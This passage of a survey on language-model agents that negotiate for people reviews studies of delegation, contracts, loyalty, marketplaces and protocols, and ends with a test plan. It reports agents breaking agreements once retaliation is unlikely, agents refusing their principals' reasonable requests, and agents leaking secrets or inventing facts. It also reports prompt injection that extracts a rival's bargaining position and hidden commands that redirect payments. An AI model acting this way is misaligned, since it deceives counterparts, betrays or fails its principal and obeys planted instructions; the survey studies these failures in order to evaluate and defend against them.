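The first term accounts for differences between the agents' preferences and their principals', and counts for more when a principal cares more strongly ($\hat{m}^i$). $K$ is a constant that depends on how one measures differences between utility functions. The bracket covers the agents' average utility, where $w_0$ is the average in the worst equilibrium when every agent plays perfectly, $w_\epsilon$ is the worst average when they make mistakes of a given size, $w_\star$ is the best average they could achieve, and CC is their collective capabilities. The factor $r^*$ converts the agents' units into the principals'.

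The remainder $R$ disappears if every agent's utilities have the same scale relative to its principal's. If these relative scales differ, even agents that score 1 on control and on collective capabilities guarantee the principals only a Pareto optimal outcome. They may not reach the highest total utility because they add up utilities with the wrong weights, as a single robot does when Alice's utilities are on a larger scale than Bob's.

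The effect of small mistakes is harder to limit. Sourbut and colleagues show that in some games where perfect play leads to the best possible result, the result can be nearly the worst possible if each agent plays slightly less than perfectly. In many games the damage is much smaller.

The simulations held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, with 25 random games at each step. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. In these small games, with about ten outcomes each, alignment mattered more than capabilities. Alignment was also easier to estimate from a sample of outcomes and utilities. Estimating capabilities requires knowing how well the agents could have done and seeing them act both alone and together. So if Alice and Bob have only tested their robots separately, they know little about how well the robots will cooperate.

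The model leaves out how an agent learns what its principal wants, and a principal may have a reason to mislead its own agent. Suppose Alice's robot bargains too softly. If she tells it how hungry she really is, it settles for half the cake, worth 20 to her. If she claims to be starving, it holds out for two thirds, worth 25. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves that the most a principal can gain by lying is the gap in value, to the principal, between what the agent does when told the truth and the best that any report could make it do. Here that gap is 5. If no report would make the robot hold out for three quarters, its failure to do so gives Alice no reason to lie.

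A delegate can therefore be far from perfect and still receive truthful reports, as long as lying to it wouldn't get a better result. In 60,000 random games, the average gap to the best possible action was 1.64, but the average gain from lying was only 1.17.

### Agreements between agents that play Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete to control a map of Europe. Before each turn, the players negotiate in private. Then they all move at once, and the rules don't require them to keep their agreements. Armies often need support from another player's army to advance, so alliances matter. Each turn has $10^{21}$ to $10^{64}$ legal combinations of moves, too many for any computer to check.

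In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. One neural network suggested likely moves and another estimated each player's chance of winning from a given position. The researchers kept both networks fixed and added two ways for the agents to negotiate.

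The first offered only a peace agreement, under which two agents wouldn't attack each other on the next turn or help anyone else attack either of them. The agreement took effect if both agents proposed it. Each agent simulated the next turn with and without the agreement, and proposed it if peace improved its chance of winning.

The second let agents agree on exact moves. Each agent could propose one deal, consisting of a move for each side, to each of the others, and then choose one deal from those it had made or received. A deal took effect if both agents chose it. To find good proposals, an agent sampled promising moves for both sides, simulated each combination, and scored it by the Nash product of the two agents' gains in their chances of winning.

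The Nash product depends on what each agent falls back on if a deal fails, and with seven players that fallback may be another deal. Kramár and colleagues therefore had the agents simulate bargaining among all the players. In each round, the simulation picked the best deal for every pair and updated each agent's fallback based on the best deal it could get elsewhere. Owners of a shared machine would face the same problem if some of them could leave together and build another one.

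Agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. With peace agreements, the advantage was up to 56%. The program enforced the agreements in these games.

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their agreements. An agent that ignored its agreements beat agents that kept theirs. Another, which assumed its partner would keep the agreement and chose its best move accordingly, won two to three times as often as the agents that kept theirs.

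They tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with a player that had broken an agreement. Others punished it for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised

$$V_i-\alpha V_j$$

where $V_i$ is the agent's own chance of winning, $V_j$ is the offender's and $\alpha$ was set to 1. When punishers were in the majority, agents that regularly broke agreements won much less often than the punishers did.

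Finally, they tuned one agent to choose the best moment to break its agreements in a game against six punishers. It waited until it had a lot to gain and the punishers had become too weak to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7% of its agreements. It won only 1.7% more often than the punishers when the agreements were for peace, and 1.0% more often when they specified exact moves. In the games where it broke a peace agreement, which lasted about 101 turns, it first did so on turn 82 on average, and it won 53% of the time.

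Similar arithmetic applies to the cake. If the robots divide a new cake every day, a robot that grabs today gains 10. If the other robot grabs every cake from then on, the first loses 7.5 a day. Retaliation therefore deters a grab if at least two more cakes will follow. But if both robots know which day is the last, both will grab on that day anyway. The threat then has no force on the day before, and by the same reasoning it fails on every earlier day. An uncertain end avoids this. If each cake has a probability $\delta$ of being followed by another, retaliation works when

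$$10\le 7.5\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which means $\delta$ must be at least 4/7, or about 57%. Two states whose agents rely on retaliation should be wary of an agreement with a fixed end date.

Punishing also harms the punishers, which may do better by leaving it to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers is only close to an equilibrium, so agents that keep learning might gradually stop punishing. Their setting also made punishment unusually easy, because everyone could see every move and knew at once who had broken an agreement.

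### Payments that change what is worth doing

Instead of punishing agents afterwards, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, change the agents' rewards before they play. One agent proposes a contract, which sets payments between the agents for every state and every combination of actions, plus a payment on signing. The contract takes effect only if all the agents accept it. They can then do whatever they like, and their rewards become

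$$R'_i(s,a)=R_i(s,a)+\theta_i(s,a),\qquad \sum_i\theta_i(s,a)=0$$

where $\theta_i$ is what agent $i$ receives, or pays if it is negative. The payments always sum to zero, so the contract only moves reward around.

For the cake, suppose a robot that grabs has to pay the other 15. If both grab, the payments cancel.

| With the contract | Bob's robot shares | Bob's robot grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's robot shares | 20, 20 | 15, 15 |
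| Alice's robot grabs | 15, 15 | 12.5, 12.5 |

Sharing is now better for each robot, whatever the other does. Both robots also have a reason to accept the contract, because without it both will grab and get 12.5 each.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if one agent proposes the contract, which may include any payments up to a large enough limit, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out. This is stronger than the result for mediators, which shows that a good equilibrium exists but doesn't rule out bad ones.

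The proof also shows that the proposer gets all the benefit, because the others won't accept less than they would get by rejecting the contract and the proposer has no reason to offer them more. If Alice's robot proposes, it can add a payment of 7.5 from Bob on signing. Alice then gets 27.5 and Bob gets 12.5, which is what he would get if his robot refused. With these fallbacks, the Nash solution would give each of them 20. If the agents take turns proposing, the highest total is no longer guaranteed, because one agent can use its contract to improve its position before the next proposal. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the payments when fairness matters, though this may lower the total.

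The theorem assumes that everyone can see the state and that the contract can depend on everyone's actions, but a contract can't penalize a robot for a grab that nobody detects. The contract is much simpler if the next state always reveals who departed from the plan, because payments can then depend on the states alone. The theorem also assumes that agents can transfer reward to one another. Two companies can do this with money, but a couple who care about cake may not be able to.

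Different beliefs would also give the robots a reason to bet against each other. Suppose Alice still gives red 90% and Bob gives it 10%, and their robots add a clause under which Bob pays Alice $x$ on red and she pays him $x$ on green. Each person expects to gain $0.9x-0.1x=0.8x$, so both robots will choose the largest $x$ the rules allow. Parties who don't want their robots to bet have to forbid such clauses or limit the payments.

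Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts on groups of two, four and eight agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one game, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody clears waste from a river. Clearing waste earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to one another. A contract could pay an agent up to 0.2 reward for each piece of waste it cleared, with the others sharing the cost. In another game, cars slowed an ambulance, which lost 100 for every time step of delay, while each car lost only 1. The ambulance could pay the cars to let it pass.

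Ordinary training worked in simple games, but in Cleanup with more agents the proposer often settled on a poor contract before the agents had learned how to respond to better ones. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents in two phases. For the first nine tenths of training, the agents played under random contracts and learned what each contract was worth. Their play then stayed fixed while they learned which contracts to propose and accept.

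In the more complex games, the two-phase method produced at least as much total reward as a single controller trained for all the agents, except in a two-agent game with little conflict to resolve. A single controller has to choose among all combinations of the agents' actions, and the number of combinations multiplies with each added agent. But in a simple investment game, the single controller did better.

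In each game, the researchers had already worked out which behaviour the contract should reward or penalise, leaving only one number to adjust. For example, the agents had to find a good payment for clearing the river, but they didn't have to discover that clearing it should be rewarded.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

The more recent *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) lets language models write the terms. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the same colour for each square they enter. One player's chips are nearly all red at the start, and the other's are nearly all blue. The players can promise to pay for each other's later moves and then break the promise. Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards.

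Without contracts, the players failed to make 32% of promised payments on average. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate contracts, which another model turned into code that moved the chips automatically. The average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

How often both players reached the goal depended on the form of the contract. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached it in 61% of games without a contract and in 79% with a coded one. With a contract in ordinary language, where a judge model read the negotiation at each move and decided what the players had agreed, both reached it in 46%. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few. But players with contracts in ordinary language made fewer additional trades,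 often because they thought the contract was enough.

On boards where one player could finish alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but didn't significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger party would therefore have had little reason to let its delegate sign one. Most of these results come from one run per board with two copies of the same model, so they are weak evidence about delegates from rival companies.

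Tewolde and colleagues did mix models, and compared several ways of getting them to cooperate in four games. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. For mediators and contracts, every player proposed one and the group chose by approval voting. On a scale where 0 means that everyone acts selfishly and 1 that everyone cooperates, the average scores were:

| Arrangement | Average score |
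|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with a full record of their past and their partners' past | 0.23 |
| New partners each round, with a record of their own past games only | 0.32 |
| The same partner each round | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

In theory, all of these arrangements except the first can sustain full cooperation, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned more. This raised the scores for repeated play with one partner, mediators and contracts to at least 0.99, but lowered the score without any arrangement to 0.02. This suggests that competition between delegates needn't destroy cooperation if something holds them to their agreements.

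The contracts in these experiments were enforced automatically. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) let agents break their contracts, and they did when it was convenient. The agents also negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple program that made gradual concessions, and they left out terms for possible future circumstances. Forbidding them to break contracts, or having them deal with each other repeatedly, made them more reliable but often reduced utility substantially.

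Unlike Critch's model, these models don't let the parties keep different beliefs. They differ in what else the delegates must know in common and in what makes them keep to a plan.

| Model | What the delegates know in common | What makes them keep to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised POMDP | One set of probabilities, one utility function, and the protocol for sharing observations | They have the same aim, so none gains by departing from the best plan |
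| Partially observable stochastic game | The rules and everyone's utility function | Each delegate's own interest |
| Mediator | The game and the mediator's rule | The mediator acts for every delegate that hands over its decision |
| Delegation game | The agents' possible actions and utilities | Left open, and measured only by its results |
| Diplomacy agents | The board, the rules and all past moves | The program at first, and later the threat of retaliation |
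| Formal contracts | The state, everyone's actions and the contract | Automatic payments |
| Contracts that language models write | The board and the terms they negotiated | Code, or a judge model that interprets the terms |

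## Testing language models that negotiate for people

Suppose Alice wants a language model to bargain with Bob for her. Before she relies on it, she needs to know whether it works for her or for whoever it is talking to, whether it finds agreements that benefit both sides, whether it keeps her secrets, and whether it does what it promises. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so each needs its own measure.

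| Question | Measure | What can make the score misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Is the delegate loyal? | Alice's gain over her fallback against a fixed counterpart, and how often the delegate refuses her own reasonable requests | A weak counterpart makes every delegate look good |
| Does it get close to the frontier? | How much better some other policy would be for both parties | With private fallbacks, even perfect negotiators fall short |
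| Does it keep secrets? | How often it reveals a withheld fact, and how much better an outsider can guess the fact after reading the conversation | A model that refuses to talk leaks nothing |
| Does it keep its word? | How often it keeps promises when breaking them would pay, and what the broken ones cost the other side | A few broken promises can do most of the damage |

For the second question, a tester who knows both utility functions can calculate the shortfall of an agreed policy $\pi$:

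$$t(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ \min_j\big(\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi']-\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi]\big)$$

The shortfall is zero if no other policy is better for both parties. If the delegates agree to toss a coin for the whole cake, each party expects 5 less than from halving it, so the shortfall is 5. The tester also has to decide whose probabilities to use. If Alice and Bob agree on how likely red is, halving has no shortfall. If Alice thinks red is 90% likely, Bob thinks it is 10% likely, and the tester accepts those figures, halving has a shortfall of 7.

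A perfect score may be impossible. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that, without a subsidy, two delegates negotiating the sale of Alice's Saturday use of the robot could capture at most 84% of the average gain.

### Loyalty when an outsider is listening

Most tests of language models involve one user, and the model does well by helping that user. An agent that negotiates for someone also talks to the other party, whom it should not simply help. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, built 75 tasks to test this situation. In one example, a woman asks \$15,000 for her car, would accept \$12,000, and tells the agent to keep her minimum secret. The agent can fail her by telling a buyer that minimum, by accepting an ultimatum of \$11,500, or by remarking that she seems keen to sell, which weakens her position without revealing a figure.

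Other tasks check whether the agent leaks a secret in a document it drafts or gives away information about third parties, such as the names of witnesses. The rest are reasonable requests from the agent's own principal, for example to summarise her notes. Without those, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Li and Shi compared 13 models on 36 of the tasks. Each model did every task under three conditions: no instructions about loyalty, seven loyalty rules, and the same rules plus a tag showing who was speaking. A program searched the transcripts for withheld facts, and other language models judged whether the agent had failed. The first two columns of figures below come from a single round, and the last averages five rounds under all three conditions.

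| Model | Failures without loyalty rules | Failures with the seven rules | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Large | 9% | 6% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 17% | 17% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11% | 9% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 12% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus | 11% | 19% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 21% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 20% | 19.4% |
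| Claude Sonnet | 19% | 22% | 19.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 43% | 61% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44% | 76% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 71% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 79% | 75.3% |

The top place means little, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's results varied more between rounds than any other model's. The gap between the first nine models and the last three is much larger than this variation. The gap also appeared on 24 tasks that Li and Shi wrote later, where GPT-5 failed 93% of the time.

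The two groups fail differently. The last three models refused reasonable requests in 67% of runs and leaked something in only 3%. The first nine refused in 14% and leaked in 12%, rising to 18% on the later tasks. So GPT-5 keeps its principal's secrets but often doesn't do the work. Alice can see a refusal and try another model, but she may never find out about a leak, so she most needs to know how often a model leaks, which a single failure rate doesn't show.

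The harm from a leak also depends on what is leaked. Alice would like Bob to know about her pie, because the Nash solution gives her 22.5 with that fallback and 20 without it. She would do worse if her delegate revealed that the pie had spoiled.

The seven rules include treating the other side as an unverified stranger and keeping offers within the principal's private limit. They halved Qwen3-32B's failures, but made no clear difference to the first nine models as a group and made the last three worse. They also led the model to treat its own principal as the stranger. It refused her in nine of 12 tasks chosen to provoke this, and in only three with the tag.

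Li and Shi then tried to train smaller models to leak less without refusing more. They trained the models to imitate a larger one, used reinforcement learning and added data, but reducing one kind of failure tended to increase the other. They conclude that the trade-off is a structural limit. That conclusion seems too strong for experiments on models with eight billion parameters, especially since DeepSeek-V3.1 fails much less often overall than Claude Sonnet.

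They also cite Anthropic's experience with two larger models. Training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had contributed to dishonest behaviour in Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, which was then easier to scam and worse at getting good deals. This is a different trade-off, between hard bargaining and honesty, and arguably a more worrying one for anyone dealing with somebody else's delegate.

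The exact percentages may be unreliable for several reasons. The outsiders in the tasks were language models, and people may be better at extracting secrets. Three judge models agreed perfectly on 60 transcripts, but Li and Shi had chosen those because the verdict was clear. On borderline transcripts from one of the small trained models, two judges agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills by phone. Li and Shi also directed a coding agent that ran the experiments and wrote the paper.

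### Getting a deal and getting a good one

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, so only the instructions differed. The agents took part in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair's price, a lease or a job offer. The lease and the job offer had several terms, so both sides could gain if each gave way on the terms that mattered less to it.

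The organisers scored how much each agent got for its own side, how much the two sides got in total, how the other agent rated the negotiation in a questionnaire, and how many turns the negotiation took. They also had GPT-4.5 rate how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was.

Warm agents reached more deals. In negotiations over several terms, the extra deals earned them more points overall, even though they got less per deal than other agents. Dominant agents got more per deal, but the two sides' combined gain was smaller. Warmth should therefore matter more to a party with a poor fallback than to one with a good one. But warmth was not assigned at random, and people who write warm instructions may also write better ones in other respects.

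The agent that took the most for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made the other model reveal its bargaining position. It then objected to any offer worse than it had learned it could get. It ranked in the bottom 4% on the other agents' ratings of how they felt afterwards. The best all-round agent had to work out its aims, limits and likely trade-offs before it started talking, and had safeguards to keep that analysis private. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for value claimed. Alice would want her delegate to prepare the same way, and she should test it against an agent that uses prompt injection.

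Delegates also have to find someone to deal with. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, where language models did the searching, asking, offering and paying. A customer's utility from a purchase was

$$U=V F-P$$

where $P$ is the price, $V$ is twice the average price of what the customer wanted, and $F$ is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. If someone wants a meal that costs \$10 on average, somewhere with parking, then $V$ is \$20. Finding one for \$9 is worth \$11 to them. Buying a \$9 meal somewhere without parking costs them \$9 and gets them nothing.

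This measure combines two kinds of failure. A delegate that pays \$12 for the right meal loses \$3 for its customer, but the restaurant gains the same \$3, so the deal is no less efficient. A delegate that buys the wrong meal reduces the combined gain of the customer and the restaurant. A tester can separate loyalty from efficiency by recording the restaurant's gain too.

When the market showed each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. Lengthening their search results from three to a hundred lowered customers' total utility by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, though GPT-5 was on its minimal reasoning setting. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

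The models also tended to take whichever offer arrived first, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues used identical businesses in a related test of listing order. If the offers were equal here too, the models lost nothing by taking the first one, but the same habit could lead to worse deals when a better offer arrives later. In a negotiation between two parties, it would favor whoever proposes first.

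The models varied more in how well they resisted manipulation. Some businesses put invented awards, scare stories about competitors or hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models often responded to the hidden commands by sending all the payments to the business that used them.

### A trial with real people

In most of this research, nobody owns the goods or is affected by the deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), for example, buyer and seller models haggled over real consumer products, but for imaginary owners. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices, and each employee got a budget of \$100. Their agents then traded on the office's messaging system for a week without consulting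 them. In the version whose deals were binding, the agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the same market to compare models. In two of the four versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For 44 items that sold in both mixed versions, once through each model, Opus got \$3.64 more.

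A broader estimate uses all 782 transactions and compares prices for the same item. Opus as a seller got \$2.68 more than Haiku would have, and as a buyer it paid \$2.45 less. The median price was \$12, so this is a considerable advantage. The estimate adds the two effects together, which implies the following prices relative to a deal between two Haiku agents:

| | Buyer has Haiku | Buyer has Opus |
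|---|---|---|
| Seller has Haiku | No difference | \$2.45 lower |
| Seller has Opus | \$2.68 higher | \$0.23 higher |

If both sides upgrade to the better model, the price hardly changes. Each person still has a reason to pay for the upgrade, because otherwise they would be the only one without it. The extra deals may benefit both sides, but when one side gets a better price, the other loses that money. Anthropic notes that earlier work on model size reached a similar conclusion.

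People didn't clearly notice the difference. They rated deals by the two models as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is even-handed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the result they got with Opus and 11 the result with Haiku. Anthropic reads this as a sign that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. That may be true, but at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the trial was too small to show whether people notice a slight difference or none.

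Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. This doesn't necessarily contradict the competition, where people had days to refine their instructions and the model was weaker. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive. Even so, one agent falsely told another that it had been busy moving into a new home. That was harmless between colleagues arranging a day out with a dog, but an agent that invents facts while negotiating a contract between two companies could ruin the agreement or commit its company to a false claim.

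### Can a model learn by negotiating with itself?

Developers can also train models to negotiate. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on 1,100 invented dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing personas. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect the client's confidentiality, and the other wants justice for the prisoner.

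Training repeats the following loop:

1. The program picks a dilemma and a pair of personas. It gives one persona to the model being trained and the other to a frozen copy of that model.
2. The two copies take turns proposing solutions, for at most seven rounds. Each sees only the last two rounds of the conversation.
3. After each round, a judge model, GPT-4o mini, decides whether they have settled on one concrete plan. Minor details can remain open.
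4. If they have, the model being trained writes up the solution, and GPT-4o mini gives it a score from 0 to 5. If they never agree, the score is zero.
5. The program runs eight negotiations for the same dilemma and compares their scores. It makes the messages from the better ones more likely and those from the worse ones less likely.

For the comparison, negotiation $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the value

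$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If seven negotiations score 4 and one ends without agreement, the seven get about 0.4 each and the failure gets about −2.6, so the model learns strongly to avoid whatever led to the failure. The training adjusts the messages in the conversation but not the write-up, because the aim is to improve how the model negotiates.

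During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 compared the models' solutions to 100 new conflicts. The results exclude cases where its choice depended on the order of the solutions. When the models' word choice included some randomness, GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's solutions over the original's 63% of the time. It chose them over the solutions of a version trained for the same scores without negotiation 73% of the time. That version was worse than the original at resolving conflicts. Tests of general ability showed little change.

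However, two copies of one model are a poor substitute for two parties. The score measures "collective agency", a standard that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, rather than how well the result serves either persona. Both copies also have instructions to raise that score and to consider the other's aims. This is close to the decentralised POMDP used for separate robots, in which the agents share one objective, although the personas make it look like a conflict.

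The copies also have no fallback. Failing to agree always scores zero, so the training rewards agreement even when one side should walk away. If Alice's delegate kept the habit of agreeing in the cake negotiation, it might accept a quarter of the cake when she has a pie worth 15 at home. Because the two copies have the same knowledge, vocabulary and blind spots, they probably understand each other more easily than models from rival companies would.

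Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that quick agreement may be premature compromise and that they didn't measure how well the solutions met each side's aims. They also didn't test which part of the training caused the improvement. Their results support using such a model to suggest compromises to people who are free to reject them. Someone training a delegate would want a score that depends on how much the delegate's own party gains over its fallback, counterparts that run on different models, and cases where the right outcome is no deal.

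### What a protocol adds

Alice's delegate, however good, can't stop Bob's from acting first or prove afterwards what the two agreed. A protocol can partly solve these problems. *MPAC* specifies one in which the agents of several principals send their messages through a coordinator, a program that puts all the messages in one order.

Suppose Alice's robot needs the oven at six to bake a cake and Bob's needs it then for bread. Under *MPAC*, each robot announces what it intends to do and what it will use. The coordinator detects that both have named the oven and sends them a conflict report. Each robot can accept the other's claim or dispute it. If they can't agree, they take the dispute to an arbiter whose authority the session's rules define from the start. If nobody decides in time, the coordinator rejects further changes to the oven.

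Every change must include a digital fingerprint of the state before and after it, and the coordinator rejects changes based on outdated information. Important messages also carry a number that rises over time, so the parties can later check what each of them knew when it acted. For agents from different organisations, *MPAC* recommends a mode in which an agent must get authorisation before it changes anything.

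These rules also affect the bargaining, because a frozen oven is what both parties get if they fail to agree. If Bob can easily buy bread, he loses less from the freeze than Alice does and can hold out for better terms. The parties should therefore negotiate what happens after a deadlock as carefully as the rest of the agreement.

The tests of *MPAC* cover much less than its specification does. Its designers wrote two versions of the software and ran 223 automated tests, 66 of which checked whether an agent could get around the rules, for instance by appointing itself arbiter. They also ran seven demonstrations. In one, two Claude agents planned overlapping changes to the same program, and both said the urgent security fix should go first. In another, a third Claude agent acted as arbiter.

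The only performance comparison ran each method once, with Claude Sonnet 4. Three agents reviewed some code in 27 seconds using the protocol and in 132 seconds when they worked one after another with a human mediating. Any scheme that let them work at the same time would produce some of that speedup.

None of this shows how agents behave when they would gain by lying about their intentions. The specification also assumes an honest coordinator and leaves open how organisations would verify one another's signatures. In the demonstration with two users on separate machines, the coordinator ran on one user's side, an arrangement rival companies would be unlikely to accept. But the protocol would make it easier to measure how often agents keep their promises, because a tester could compare what each agent announced with what it did. Promise-keeping is worth checking for every model, because the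 models in Wyse and colleagues' experiment with coloured chips differed widely in how many promises they broke.

### How old the evidence is

The studies cover different generations of models, and none of them includes the newest ones from the largest developers.

| Study | Models tested | Evidence on later models |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation competition | GPT-4o mini | None on the same cases |
| *Magentic Marketplace* | GPT-4o to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, small open models | None in the same market |
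| *Project Deal* | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | None with real goods |
| *Learning to Negotiate* | Qwen3-14B | None for this training method |
| *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* | 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B | Indirect, from Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.8 |
| *MPAC* | Claude Sonnet 4 in the timed run | None for the timed run |

Some of the weaknesses will probably fade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already resisted hidden commands much better than GPT-4o did. But newer models aren't always better for this purpose. Qwen3.5-27B failed far more of the loyalty tasks than the older Qwen3-32B. The advantage of a strong model over a weak one is likely to last as long as people use models of different strengths, even if all models improve.

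### A test plan

A reviewer who has to approve a delegate could proceed as follows.

1. Write cases in which both sides' utilities and fallbacks are known, so that the shortfall $t$ can be calculated. In some of them, make the fallbacks better than any possible deal, as with the race for the cake. The right result there is no agreement.
2. Run every case with four pairings: two strong models, two weak ones, and one of each with the strong model on either side. Swap the roles and repeat. To find what a weaker delegate costs Alice, change only her model and compare her gains. Include models from different developers as well as copies of the same one. If the cost is large, the parties could agree to use equally strong models.
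3. Give the delegate secrets and have both people and models press it for them. Also ask someone who has read the conversation to guess Alice's fallback, and compare the guess with one from someone who hasn't. If 59 independent runs produce no leak, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the leak rate in such cases is below 5%. After one leak, it takes 93 runs to support the same claim.
4. Mix in reasonable requests from the delegate's own party, and report refusals separately from leaks.
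5. Let the delegates make promises that nobody enforces, and make some of them profitable to break. Include long series in which the best opportunity comes late, since one of the Diplomacy agents kept nearly all its agreements until breaking one paid well. Record what each broken promise cost the other side.
6. Try hidden commands, false credentials and ultimatums. Change the order in which equally good offers arrive, then make a later offer better, and see whether the delegate waits for it.
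7. Run a small trial with real people and modest stakes, using a log that both sides can check. Ask them how satisfied they are, then show them what a stronger delegate got in the same case, because they may not be able to judge this for themselves.
8. Keep some cases secret, and repeat the tests whenever either party changes its model or its instructions. A new model on Bob's side can change Alice's results even if her own delegate stays the same.
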